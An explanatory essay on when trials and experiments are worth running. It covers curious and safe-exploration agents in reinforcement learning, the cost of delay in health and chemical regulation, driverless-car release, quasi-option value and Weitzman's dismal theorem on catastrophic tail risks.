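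### An agent that has to try everything

In theory, an agent can avoid the noise problem entirely by measuring information gain exactly. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, called Inq, for "inquisitive". Inq assigns a probability to every environment a computer could simulate, including random ones. For each number of steps, it finds the expedition that it expects to reveal most about which environment it is in. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next step, up to a cap that falls quickly as expeditions get longer. The cap is ½ for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for each step of a two-step one. The rest of the time, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward.

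They proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal. In any computable environment, its performance eventually approaches the best still possible from its situation at that time, as long as it doesn't plan further and further ahead as time passes. Ignoring opportunities the agent has already lost weakens the guarantee considerably. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that destroys itself on its first step, and earns nothing afterwards, also meets the definition, because nothing better is possible from there.

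A year later, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that the guarantee itself leads an agent towards destruction. Their theorem has two main assumptions:

- The agent is certain to become optimal, in the sense above, in every computable environment.
- The real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent ever closer to the maximum possible reward for good.

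So, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

To see why, suppose the agent has jumped off a roof twice and never does it again. A second world is identical to the real one, except that a third jump brings maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, because they differ only after a third jump. It therefore wouldn't jump in the second world either, and it wouldn't be optimal there because it would miss the reward. So an agent that is certain to become optimal in every world must jump again. The same argument applies after any number of jumps and to any other plan, so the agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt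 at some plan carries at least a fixed chance of destruction, one of them will eventually destroy the agent.

A robot would count as "incapacitated" if its operator fenced off every hazard so that it could never destroy itself, even if it still lifted boxes perfectly well. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, but argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of other capacity to lose access to every means of destroying itself. The theorem doesn't predict what will happen to an ordinary robot with an RND bonus, because no such robot has a guarantee for every computable environment, and no program that could actually run can have the strong guarantee.

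The theorem matters more as a warning about what designers should aim for. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Without that assumption, an agent that is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy can't also be safe.

An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee and weighing what it might gain from a trial against what it might lose. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 on every step after that. The agent assigns a probability of 25% to the date having already come and 50% to it never coming. It should try the second action once at the start, because doing so raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the date will never come rises to 99%. Another try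 is then worth at most 0.46, so it should stop. The agent may miss a better reward, but stopping is the right decision given its evidence.

The two papers' experiments show how much the environment matters. In 2019, on grids without traps, Inq did about as well as two rival agents at 10×10 and better than one of them at 20×20. The 2020 experiments used a 10×10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. Inq and its rivals explored until they fell into a trap, and then lost 30 points on every step from then on.

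### Making curiosity answer to the decision

The table shows how far the noise filters and five other remedies correct each fault.

| Remedy | Facts that change no decision | Noise | Answers available elsewhere | Dangerous states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise filters | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Learning progress | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Information-directed sampling | Mostly | Yes | If cheaper sources are among its options | If its model includes the harm and the harm is repairable |
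| Curiosity inside a learned model | No | Depends on the bonus | Partly | While the agent only imagines |
| Safety constraints | No | No | No | If its models include the hazard |
| Exploring through a mentor | No | Yes | Partly | While the mentor is in charge |

Information-directed sampling comes closest to the necessity test. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, count only information about which action is best, and weigh it against what the agent gives up to get it. At each step the agent minimises

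(expected regret)² / expected information gain about the best action

with regret measured here against the best action, not against a mentor.

For example, suppose the fast lift has a 20% chance of being better than the old one by $5 a box, and is otherwise worse by $5. An operator that knew which was better would earn $1 more per box, on average, than one that always used the old lift. The old lift's expected regret is therefore $1, and the fast lift's is $4. If using the fast lift once provides 0.5 bits about which is better and using the old lift provides none, using the fast lift every time gives a ratio of 4²/0.5, or 32. Using it for a randomly chosen third of the boxes lowers the ratio to 24, the minimum. Watching a noisy TV provides no information about the lifts, so it could never lower the ratio.

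The agent's total expected regret over T choices is at most

√(λ × H × T)

where λ is the average ratio and H is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best. Four times as many choices only double this limit. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) extends the method to reinforcement learning and reports that it often does better than Thompson sampling, sometimes dramatically.

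But the ratio doesn't depend on how many choices remain. With only one box left to lift, a trial has no residual value, yet the agent would still use the fast lift a third of the time, at an average cost of $1. The method can account for cheaper sources if the designer adds simulator runs and questions to the available actions and assigns them costs. The regret limits hold only for problems in which a bad choice leaves the next choice open, so they don't cover a lift that destroys the robot.

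An agent can also be curious in a learned model instead of the real world. Reddy and colleagues' ReQueST worked partly this way, generating unfamiliar behaviour in a model and asking a person to judge it. An imagined crash does no damage, and some imagined trials can replace real ones, but imagined trials can't show where the model differs from the world. If the agent then uses its model to plan a route to whatever it finds most uncertain, it may just reach a real hazard sooner.

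Safety constraints deal with hazards directly. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw several models of how the world might behave and require the agent to stay within its safety limits in all of them. They also replace the curiosity bonus with a constraint on the agent's uncertainty. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent very probably stays safe throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy in a limited time. They also test the method in simulation and on real robots.

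The protection works only if at least one of the sampled models contains the hazard. If a tenth of the plausible models contain it, five independently drawn models will all miss it 59% of the time, and twenty will all miss it 12% of the time. Vignola and colleagues can also use an ensemble of neural networks as their set of models, but its members may all make the same mistake, as with the ensembles described earlier. The constraints can also allow a safe trial that is unnecessary because the engineer already knows the answer.

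Cohen and colleagues proposed a different use for curiosity in their 2020 paper. Their agent, Mentee, calculates an expected information gain much as Inq does, but uses it to decide when to hand control to a mentor. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and hands over control less and less often. On the grid with traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor, Inq and the other agents.

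The mentor may still run unnecessary trials. Mentee also chooses its own actions on the other 93% of steps, and Cohen and colleagues warn that it could destroy itself during one of them if it learns the wrong lesson from what the mentor showed it.

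## The cost of delay

Every source of evidence takes time. While the warehouse operator waits for a result, it may be using a worse lift than it could be. A late result also informs fewer decisions. If the operator will replace its robots in 100 weeks, a trial that ends in week 99 can improve only one week of lifting, however conclusive it is.

Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, measure this loss by calculating a study's EVSI twice. The first calculation assumes that the result is available at once. The second uses the date on which it would really arrive, and gives the expected value of delayed sample information. Then

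cost of delay = value of an immediate result − value of the same result when it arrives

### Ten weeks out of a hundred

Suppose that, after using the cheaper sources, the operator estimates a gain of $20,000, spread evenly over the next 100 weeks, with a standard deviation of $40,000. A conclusive trial would be worth $7,900 if it took no time. The trial's cost of $6,000 has so far included an allowance for delay. Now suppose that it covers only the running costs and the expected harm, and that the trial lasts ten weeks.

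If the operator keeps the old lift everywhere else until the trial ends, it gives up a tenth of the expected gain, or $2,000. It can use the trial's result for only the remaining 90 weeks, so the result is worth $7,100 instead of $7,900. Subtracting the $2,000 leaves $5,100, which is less than the trial costs, so the trial fails the necessity test.

The operator could instead adopt the new lift across the warehouse immediately and study a few robots closely for ten weeks. It would then lose none of the expected gain, so the trial would be worth the full $7,100 and would pass.

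Write v for the trial's value without delay, d for the fraction of the period that the trial takes up, and m for the estimated gain. When m is positive,

value if the operator holds the new method back = (1 − d) × v − d × m

value if the operator adopts it meanwhile = (1 − d) × v

With these figures, the trial is worth running only if it takes less than seven weeks in the first case, or at most 24 weeks in the second.

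The sign of m affects the trial's value only when there is a delay. If the estimate were −$20,000, the operator would keep the old lift during the trial anyway, and the trial would be worth $7,100. Waiting costs more when the operator holds back a method that it already expects to be better.

### Only in research, or approval with research

Health services face the same choice with new treatments. *When Does NICE Recommend the Use of Health Technologies Within a Programme* (Longworth, Youn and colleagues, 2013) describes two options that NICE has besides approving or rejecting a treatment. "Only in research" restricts the treatment to patients in a study. "Approval with research" makes it routinely available while the research continues. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and Longworth, 2016) treats the decision as depending on both the value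 of evidence and the value of access.

Approval with research looks better in the warehouse example because the operator can switch back for free. Eckermann and Willan showed in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (2007) that when reversing a decision is costly, research is worth less once the treatment is in use. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) explains that a bad result is then less likely to justify a reversal, and each reversal brings a smaller benefit.

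If switching back would cost the operator $10,000 to retrain its staff and refit the old grippers, the chance that the trial would lead it to switch back falls from 31% to 22%. The value of a trial that runs alongside adoption falls from $7,100 to $4,500. The best plan then depends on the trial's cost. The table shows each plan's expected gain over adopting the new lift and never testing it.

| Plan | Trial costs $6,000, switching back is free | Trial costs $6,000, switching back costs $10,000 | Trial costs $3,000, switching back costs $10,000 |
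|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt without a trial | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hold back and test | −$900 | −$900 | +$2,100 |
| Adopt and test | +$1,100 | −$1,500 | +$1,500 |

"Only in research" is therefore best when reversal is expensive and the research is cheap enough to be worth doing. Waiting can be worth much more if the harm is permanent. In Vervaart's kidney-cancer example, a slower reversal also made waiting the better choice.

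Approval can also make the research harder to do. Patients who can get a treatment from their own doctor have less reason to join a study that might assign them the old one. Healthcare Economist (2026) warns that manufacturers may put off finishing a trial after conditional approval, since they are already selling the product, and that enforcement is often weak. Similarly, if the ten-week trial is never finished, the operator has adopted the new lift without the evidence the trial was meant to provide. This problem matters more as conditional approval becomes more common, and *NICE's new methods* describes it as the intended norm for promising treatments that have not yet been shown to work or to be worth their price.

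*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applies these considerations to repairing complex aneurysms of the abdominal aorta from inside the blood vessel. Hospitals that already had the operating facilities and imaging would need little new equipment, but surgical teams would need training, and the operation could not be reversed. There had been no randomised trials. Few patients could benefit, so perfect information would be worth only about £11 million across the UK, too little to justify a large, long trial. But most of the uncertainty was about deaths from the operation, which a study with a short follow-up could measure. Since researchers could do such a study without approval, the analysis favoured "only in research".

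### Fast and slow tests of chemicals

Hagiwara and colleagues developed their framework for chemicals that people are already exposed to, where harm may continue during the wait for evidence. They compare two hypothetical toxicity tests. The fast one takes a year, costs $5,000 and narrows the uncertainty about the harmful dose to a factor of 10,000. The slow one takes five years, costs $5 million and narrows it to a factor of 100. About 350 million people are exposed, and any new controls take another two years to introduce. The model adds up the costs of illness and of controls over 20 years, discounting future costs by 5% a year.

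The value of each test depends on how the regulator makes decisions. A benefit-risk regulator chooses the reduction in exposure with the lowest expected total cost, and can always act on the evidence it has. A target-risk regulator ignores the cost of controls. It cuts exposure by 90%, but only once it is at least 95% sure that the risk exceeds a fixed limit.

In the first application the chemical can kill, and the model values each death at $8.8 million. In the second it causes brief breathing problems, valued at $50 each. These are the results, in billions of dollars, when the harmful dose is initially uncertain by a factor of ten million:

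| Harm and regulator | Test | Value if immediate | Cost of delay | Value on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, benefit-risk | Fast | 9.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| Death, benefit-risk | Slow | 11.3 | 13.5 | −2.3 |
| Death, target-risk | Fast | 31.4 | 2.6 | 28.9 |
| Death, target-risk | Slow | 36.7 | 13.6 | 23.1 |
| Breathing problems, benefit-risk | Fast | 11.7 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Breathing problems, benefit-risk | Slow | 13.7 | 18.7 | −4.9 |
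| Breathing problems, target-risk | Fast | 35.4 | 2.9 | 32.5 |
| Breathing problems, target-risk | Slow | 49.7 | 18.4 | 31.3 |

The slow test always provides more valuable information, but in all four cases its longer delay outweighs that advantage. For the benefit-risk regulator, the slow test is worse than no test. Even perfect information about the deadly chemical would lose that regulator $2.0 billion if it took five years to arrive.

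A negative value is surprising, because a decision-maker can always ignore a result. It arises because the regulator in the model can't act while a test is under way. Based on the evidence it already has, the benefit-risk regulator would cut exposure to the deadly chemical by 73%, but if it orders the slow test, it does nothing for five years. A regulator that could impose the 73% cut now and adjust it later for free would lose at most the price of the test. Much of the cost of delay in the table therefore comes from doing nothing during the test, as it did when the operator held back the lift.

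The fast test doesn't always have the higher net benefit. Hagiwara and colleagues also tried a case with less initial uncertainty, and one where some of the uncertainty was about exposure, which neither test can reduce. Across the twelve combinations of harm, regulator and uncertainty, the fast test did better in seven and the slow test in five. The slow test led by the most when the target-risk regulator was unsure about exposure to the deadly chemical. It was then worth $6.2 billion and the fast test $20 million, because the fast test almost never made the regulator sure enough to act.

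The fast test had the better return per dollar in all twelve cases, which is unsurprising given that it costs a thousandth as much. Return per dollar is a sensible measure for an agency with a fixed budget and thousands of untested chemicals. But for a single chemical, an agency that could afford either test should compare their net benefits.

### The EPA's five-day test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose staff had helped develop the framework, then used it to evaluate a test of its own. *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024) compared this test with the traditional process, which is based on a two-year rodent study. In the new test, researchers dose rats for five days and measure gene activity in 12 tissues. They look for the highest dose that causes no coordinated change in gene activity and use it to set a safe limit for people.

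According to Harrill (2024) in *Innovations in Health Assessments*, the main assumptions are that the new process takes less than a year and costs about $200,000, while the traditional one takes eight years and costs about $4 million. In earlier data, the doses from five-day gene studies had a correlation of 0.91 with those from long animal studies and typically differed from them by a factor of nearly four. Harrill reports that this difference is about what you would expect from the variation between repeated studies of each kind.

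The EPA ran 360 scenarios, varying things like the number of people exposed, the severity of the illness and the cost of controls. For the benefit-risk regulator, the new test was best in 82% of scenarios and no test at all was best in the other 18%. For the target-risk regulator, the new test was best in 89% by net benefit and 99% by return per dollar. (These two figures evidently leave out some of the 7% of scenarios where no test was best.)

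The percentages depend on which scenarios the EPA chose to include, so the pattern is more useful. In Harrill's nine main scenarios, the benefit-risk regulator did better with the new test at low and medium exposure. In the middle scenario, the new test had a net benefit of $101 billion and the traditional one a net loss of $26 billion. At high exposure, both tests had a net loss because imposing controls immediately was better. The target-risk regulator did better with the traditional test when exposure was low, because little harm built up during the eight years and the test's extra certainty allowed the regulator to act more often.

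This assumes that nobody reduces exposure during a test. The framework also assigns no value to showing that a chemical is safe, a limitation Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge.

The same reasoning can be used against testing altogether. In *Value of information case study strongly supports use of the Threshold*, Simon, Ryman and Becker apply the framework to a default exposure limit that regulators can use for chemicals with little toxicity data. A default limit needs no new animal study, so it has almost no cost of delay. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, collaborated on the commentary. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the result depends on the default being strict enough for the chemical in question, which a test would check.

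### Releasing driverless cars before they are nearly perfect

The best-known argument that delay leads to more deaths comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they asked whether the United States should allow automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, or wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated hundreds of possible futures in which the cars spread and improved at different rates. Earlier release saved more lives over several decades in almost all of these simulations, in some cases more than half a million.

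The first cars would save very few of those lives. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2017. If automated cars did 5% of the driving and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 185 deaths a year. The large totals come from later years, when much safer cars do much more of the driving, so those totals depend on early release making that happen sooner.

They also depend on someone knowing that the first cars are 10% safer. By the usual statistical standards, confirming a difference that small from deaths alone would take roughly 50 billion miles of driving, which is impossible without a very large release. Regulators would have to rely on data on less serious crashes and on simulation. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has objected more generally that such arguments treat a hope about future safety as fact.

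In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published results from 56.7 million miles driven with no human driver. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 99%. At the average American rate, human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash over that distance, so the data can't show much about deaths.

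These results support the claim that automated cars can become much safer than people. They don't show that releasing cars at 10% would have been right, because Waymo had tested its cars for years and introduced them one city at a time. Releasing cars sooner can postpone the benefits if an early accident leads to a long suspension. In October 2023 a car operated by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

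### What a claim of urgency must show

People can overstate urgency by assuming that the new method works. The operator expects to lose $2,000 by holding the lift back for ten weeks, because its expected gain of $20,000 accounts for the chance of a loss. If it assumed that the new lift is better, which the trial is supposed to test, the expected gain would be about $40,000 and the same delay would appear to cost $4,000.

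Harrill illustrates the cost of delay with 100,000 people exposed to a chemical for five years, at a health cost of $10,000 per person per year. Ending the exposure after two years would save $3 billion if the chemical does cause that much harm. If there were only a 10% chance that it did, and it were otherwise harmless, the expected saving would be $300 million, before subtracting the cost of controls. The EPA's full analysis weights the harm by its probability, but that step is easy to leave out of a public argument.

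A delay may also postpone a benefit without destroying it. If the operator would use the new lift for 100 weeks whenever it was adopted, a ten-week wait would cost only about $190 in interest at 5% a year, instead of $2,000. But a patient who dies while a health service waits for evidence can't benefit from a later approval. If the new grippers won't arrive for ten weeks anyway, and a few robots can get theirs early, the trial delays nothing.

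Someone who claims that a decision is too urgent for a trial needs to show, on present evidence, how much would be lost by waiting and why that loss can't be recovered. They also need to show that no interim measure, such as a temporary limit on exposure or a partial release, would avoid most of the loss.

Even a real emergency may be a reason to run a different trial, such as a shorter one. Suppose the operator has to hold back the new lift during any trial, and a four-week trial would resolve 80% of the remaining variance. The four-week trial would be worth $5,400, slightly more than the ten-week trial, because it would delay adoption by six weeks less. If its cost fell in proportion to its length, to $2,400, the operator should run it.

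## Trials that risk irreversible harm

So far, the operator could pay for every harm and stay in business. Suppose the fast lift can tear open a robot's battery, starting a fire that would destroy the warehouse and end the business. When we calculate the EVSI, we assume that a trial only provides information and that the operator will still have a decision for that information to improve. After the fire, the operator would have no such decision left to make.

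Let p be the probability that the trial ends everything, and W the value of all that the operator could still do if it never ran the trial. With the trial, it gets W plus the EVSI if it survives, and it pays the cost either way:

value with the trial = (1 − p) × (W + EVSI) − cost

The trial is worth running only if this is more than W, which means

(1 − p) × EVSI > p × W + cost

Suppose the cheaper sources have left the operator exactly undecided, and the trial has a residual value of $16,000. It costs $6,000, not counting the risk of fire. If the operator's future is worth $2 million, p must be below about 0.5% for the trial to be worthwhile. If the estimated gain were $20,000 instead of zero, the limit would fall to about 0.1%. A 1% risk of fire would rule out even a free trial for the undecided operator.

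At such low probabilities the factor (1 − p) hardly matters, and the rest is the usual calculation of harm multiplied by probability. Getting W wrong is the bigger danger. An operator that counted only the $50,000 robot in W would accept a risk of up to 20%. W has to include every later decision that the fire would prevent, even those unrelated to lifting.

An operator that is unsure about p should use the probability-weighted average of its estimates. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that the risk is 10%, the average is about 1.1%. That is above the limit, so the trial fails the test, even though the most likely figure is well below the limit.

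### Six hundred clean trials

The operator can't sensibly measure p by running the trial many times. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.5%, it would need about 600 trials without a fire. If the risk were exactly 0.5%, there would be a 95% chance of a fire before the series ended. Even if the true risk were only one in 10,000, the series would have a 5.8% chance of destroying the business. The expected loss would then be about $116,000, which is more than seven times the most the information could be worth ($16,000).

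Engineers usually estimate such risks by breaking the accident into parts that they can test harmlessly. Suppose a fire starts only if the battery tears and the cut-off switch fails. Tests with dummy batteries show that the lift tears one in 50, and bench tests show that the switch fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the risk is one in 5,000, well within the limit. But testing the parts separately can't show whether the failures are independent. If the jolt that tears the battery also tends to break the switch, the risk could be as high as one in 100, which is over the limit.

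### Mistakes that a learner can take back

Much of reinforcement-learning theory assumes that mistakes are recoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment where this holds ergodic, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. In an ergodic environment, an agent can explore just by following a novelty bonus. But a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't get back into the air by itself. The theorem about curious agents described earlier shows that a duty to try everything leads to irreversible harm in environments like this.

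Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption with a requirement that the agent's policy be δ-safe, meaning that if someone ends the experiment at a random time, the agent can still get home with a probability of at least δ. The agent chooses the δ-safe policy that explores best, and it can't accept a lower δ, however much more it might learn.

They also show why some simpler definitions of safety fail. Suppose a robot can enter a room with two exits, one leading home and the other to a stairwell, and it doesn't know which is which. The room is unsafe because the robot has no safe way to find the route home. A definition that only requires a safe route to exist in every world the robot considers possible would wrongly count the room as safe.

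Planning with averages can also mislead. Suppose a door either always opens when pushed or never does, with equal probability. A robot that plans with the average treats each push as having a separate 50% chance of success, so it calculates a 99.9% chance of getting out within ten pushes, when the true chance is 50%.

A designer also cannot always list the safe actions, because an action's safety may depend on how often the agent repeats it. For example, a joint that survives ten fast lifts may break after ten thousand.

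Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test. They plan with the average results of each action but subtract a penalty for uncertainty about those results. Every policy that passes is δ-safe according to the agent's beliefs, though the test rejects some safe ones. In simulations that included Martian terrain, their agent explored better than agents using conventional methods.

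### Committing or abstaining

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either commits to an action it has already learned or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and reveals nothing. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose an unlimited amount.

In the model, each situation is a list of n numbers, and its unfamiliarity is its distance from a familiar starting point where committing is known to be worthwhile. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. For the warehouse operator, abstaining would mean using the old lift, and distance might measure how much heavier a box is than those the robots have already lifted the new way.

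Their first impossibility result concerns an agent that always commits in the first round, however strange the situation. Suppose committing at distance d earns 1 − L × d. Abstaining would have earned 0, so the agent's expected regret is at least

L × (average distance) − 1

If the average distance is infinite, so is the regret. The average can be infinite even when every possible distance is finite. For example, if the distance is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 4 with probability ⅛ and so on, each possibility adds ½ to the average, so the sum grows without limit. No later success can make up for an infinite expected loss. No box in a real warehouse is infinitely heavy, but many standard algorithms do start by trying every action once, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is.

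The other result shows that caution can't always help. Suppose the agent will face T situations, all at distance T from anything familiar. Committing always earns 1 in a good world and 1 − L × T in a bad one. The two worlds look the same at the familiar starting point, so the agent can't tell them apart until it commits. With L at 1 and T at 1,000, a single commitment in the bad world loses 999, while never committing in the good world forgoes 1,000. If the worlds are equally likely, the agent's expected regret is at least about 500 whatever it does. Regret grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per round never shrinks towards zero.

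Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can learn:

1. Draw a trusted region around the familiar starting point, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T. Always abstain outside it.
2. Divide the region into small cells, so that rewards within a cell are similar.
3. Commit in each cell until the average reward, plus an allowance for error, falls below zero. Then abstain there permanently.

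The agent is cautious about where it experiments, but inside the trusted region it keeps trying until the evidence is clearly bad. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, its expected regret grows no faster than

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of situations outside the region)

leaving out constants. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but the guarantee takes a long time to mean anything. With one number per situation and the constants set to 1, the first term alone exceeds T until about 25 million rounds. An agent that always abstained would lose at most T. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but the formula doesn't promise it.

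The agent also has to know L and how noisy the rewards are, and the reward must not drop suddenly between similar situations. Abstaining must be safe too, as it is for a warehouse that can keep using its old lift, but not for a driverless car in fast traffic.

The trusted region grows with T because an agent with a longer future has more time to make up for one large loss. Under the survival condition, a longer future instead leaves less room for risk, because it makes W larger. The two differ because an agent in Liaw and Plaut's model carries on after a mistake with a certain amount of loss, while an operator that has a fire loses its whole future. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, and suggest studying traps that an agent can never leave.

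### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied projects that would permanently destroy a natural environment. They found that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for waiting. This benefit is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

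Suppose that building in a valley would earn $10 million at first, and later either earn $50 million or lose $40 million, with equal probability. Building now is worth $15 million on average. A planner who waited but learned nothing would build later, for an average of $5 million. If she learned the answer while she waited, she would build only in the good case, for an average of $25 million. The quasi-option value is the difference between $25 million and $5 million, which is $20 million. It is the EVSI calculated for a valley that is still intact.

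A planner who forgot that she could learn would value building at $15 million and waiting at $5 million, so she would build. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes the quasi-option value as a tax on building that would correct this mistake. The tax doesn't always rule out building. If the early earnings were $30 million, building now would be worth $35 million and would be the better choice, although the quasi-option value would still be $20 million.

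The economist A. Myrick Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving the valley, which is −$10 million in the last example. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, similarly distinguishes quasi-option value from the Dixit–Pindyck option value, a net figure that economists use for investments.

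But Freeman also pointed out, as Miller and Lad (1984) did independently in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, that the argument for waiting assumes information will arrive while the valley is untouched. The planner learns nothing by waiting if only building can reveal the answer.

This can reverse the advice. Suppose the possible loss were $80 million. A planner who ignored learning would leave the valley alone, because building loses $5 million on average. But suppose she could find out which case is true by building on a tenth of it. She would earn $1 million at first. In the good case she would build on the rest and earn $50 million, and in the bad case she would lose $8 million on the part already built. That plan is worth $22 million on average, so the chance to learn is now a reason to build.

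The result depends on how much she has to build before she learns anything. If she learned nothing until she had built on nine tenths of the valley, the same plan would lose $2 million. Fisher and Hanemann accept that learning by building strengthens the case for some development, but they ask whether building is the only way to learn and how much of it is necessary. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but a project's environmental costs can usually be learned through separate research, such as a study of the medicinal properties of local plants. The published version of their paper, *Quasi-option value* (1987), concludes that a positive quasi-option value is surprisingly robust to different assumptions about learning.

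Those two questions are close to the necessity test. The operator can learn from simulation, records and asking questions while it waits, but in a real-world trial it learns by building. When the harm is irreversible, the operator has more reason to use those other sources first, and to run a small trial only for evidence they can't supply.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that there is reason to start smaller if an investment might be impossible to scale back later, and larger if it might be impossible to scale up. If a species may die out before a conservation programme can expand, a cautious planner should start with a bigger programme.

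### Harms without a known limit

The survival condition can't be applied without a figure for W. For some harms, nobody knows how bad the worst case could be, and the expected harm may depend almost entirely on events too rare for anyone to have seen. In the first hypothetical trial in the table, a disaster ten times as large is a twentieth as likely, and in the second it is a fifth as likely.

| Size of disaster | Probability, first trial | Expected loss | Probability, second trial | Expected loss |
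|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 20,000 | $500 | 1 in 5,000 | $2,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 400,000 | $250 | 1 in 25,000 | $4,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 8 million | $125 | 1 in 125,000 | $8,000 |

The first trial's total stays below $2,000 however many rows the analyst adds. The second trial's total roughly doubles with every row. Its distribution has a heavy tail, so very large disasters are rare but still too likely to ignore.

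*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that heavy tails are hard to avoid when people learn about disasters from limited data. If changes in a society's consumption follow a bell curve of unknown width, any finite set of observations leaves some chance that the curve is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a distribution with a heavier tail than any single bell curve.

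Poverty makes each remaining unit of consumption more valuable. In a standard model, the value of one more unit is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, halving consumption makes each unit worth four times as much. If y is the size of the fall on a logarithmic scale, then far out in the tail

probability × value of one more unit ≈ y^(−a) × e^(η × y)

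The exponent a grows with the amount of data. But for any finite a, the exponential eventually grows faster than the other factor shrinks, so the total is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that a society should give up almost anything today for one more certain unit of consumption in the future.

Weitzman knew that nobody would accept an infinite answer, so he set a minimum level of consumption, derived from how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. Under the theorem, the answer then grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero. With η at 2, if avoiding the catastrophe is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, and a unit of consumption at that level is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today. If avoiding it is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 0.1%, and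 a unit there is worth about a million times as much as one today. Analysts who chose different minimums could therefore reach very different conclusions from the same data.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Weitzman's original formula implies that people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of it hitting the Earth, and no society behaves like that. The infinity also comes from extraordinary poverty. If a is 10 and η is 2, the product in the formula keeps shrinking until consumption has fallen by more than 99%.

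Nordhaus also looked for heavy tails in economic history, using ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Among falls of at least 15%, disasters that left a country with half as large a share of its output were about 19 times rarer. Among falls of more than 70%, they were only about five times rarer. When η is 2, the same halving makes a unit four times as valuable. Disasters became rarer by more than that in both groups, so the expected loss stays finite. He concluded that an infinite loss would require more aversion to risk than economists normally observe.

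The evidence is less reassuring than that, because five is not much more than four and the estimate for the worst disasters is very uncertain. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Nordhaus's formula also appears to set the threshold for η one unit too high, because it uses the exponent he estimated for cumulative probabilities as if it were the exponent of the density.

Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) had answered an earlier version of these objections. He said he cared more about the basic idea than about its mathematical form. Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in his own climate models, so if its extreme results were a reason to distrust it, they were also a reason to distrust Nordhaus's conclusions. Weitzman added that many formulas for climate damage agree at low temperatures, where there is evidence, but differ enormously at high ones.

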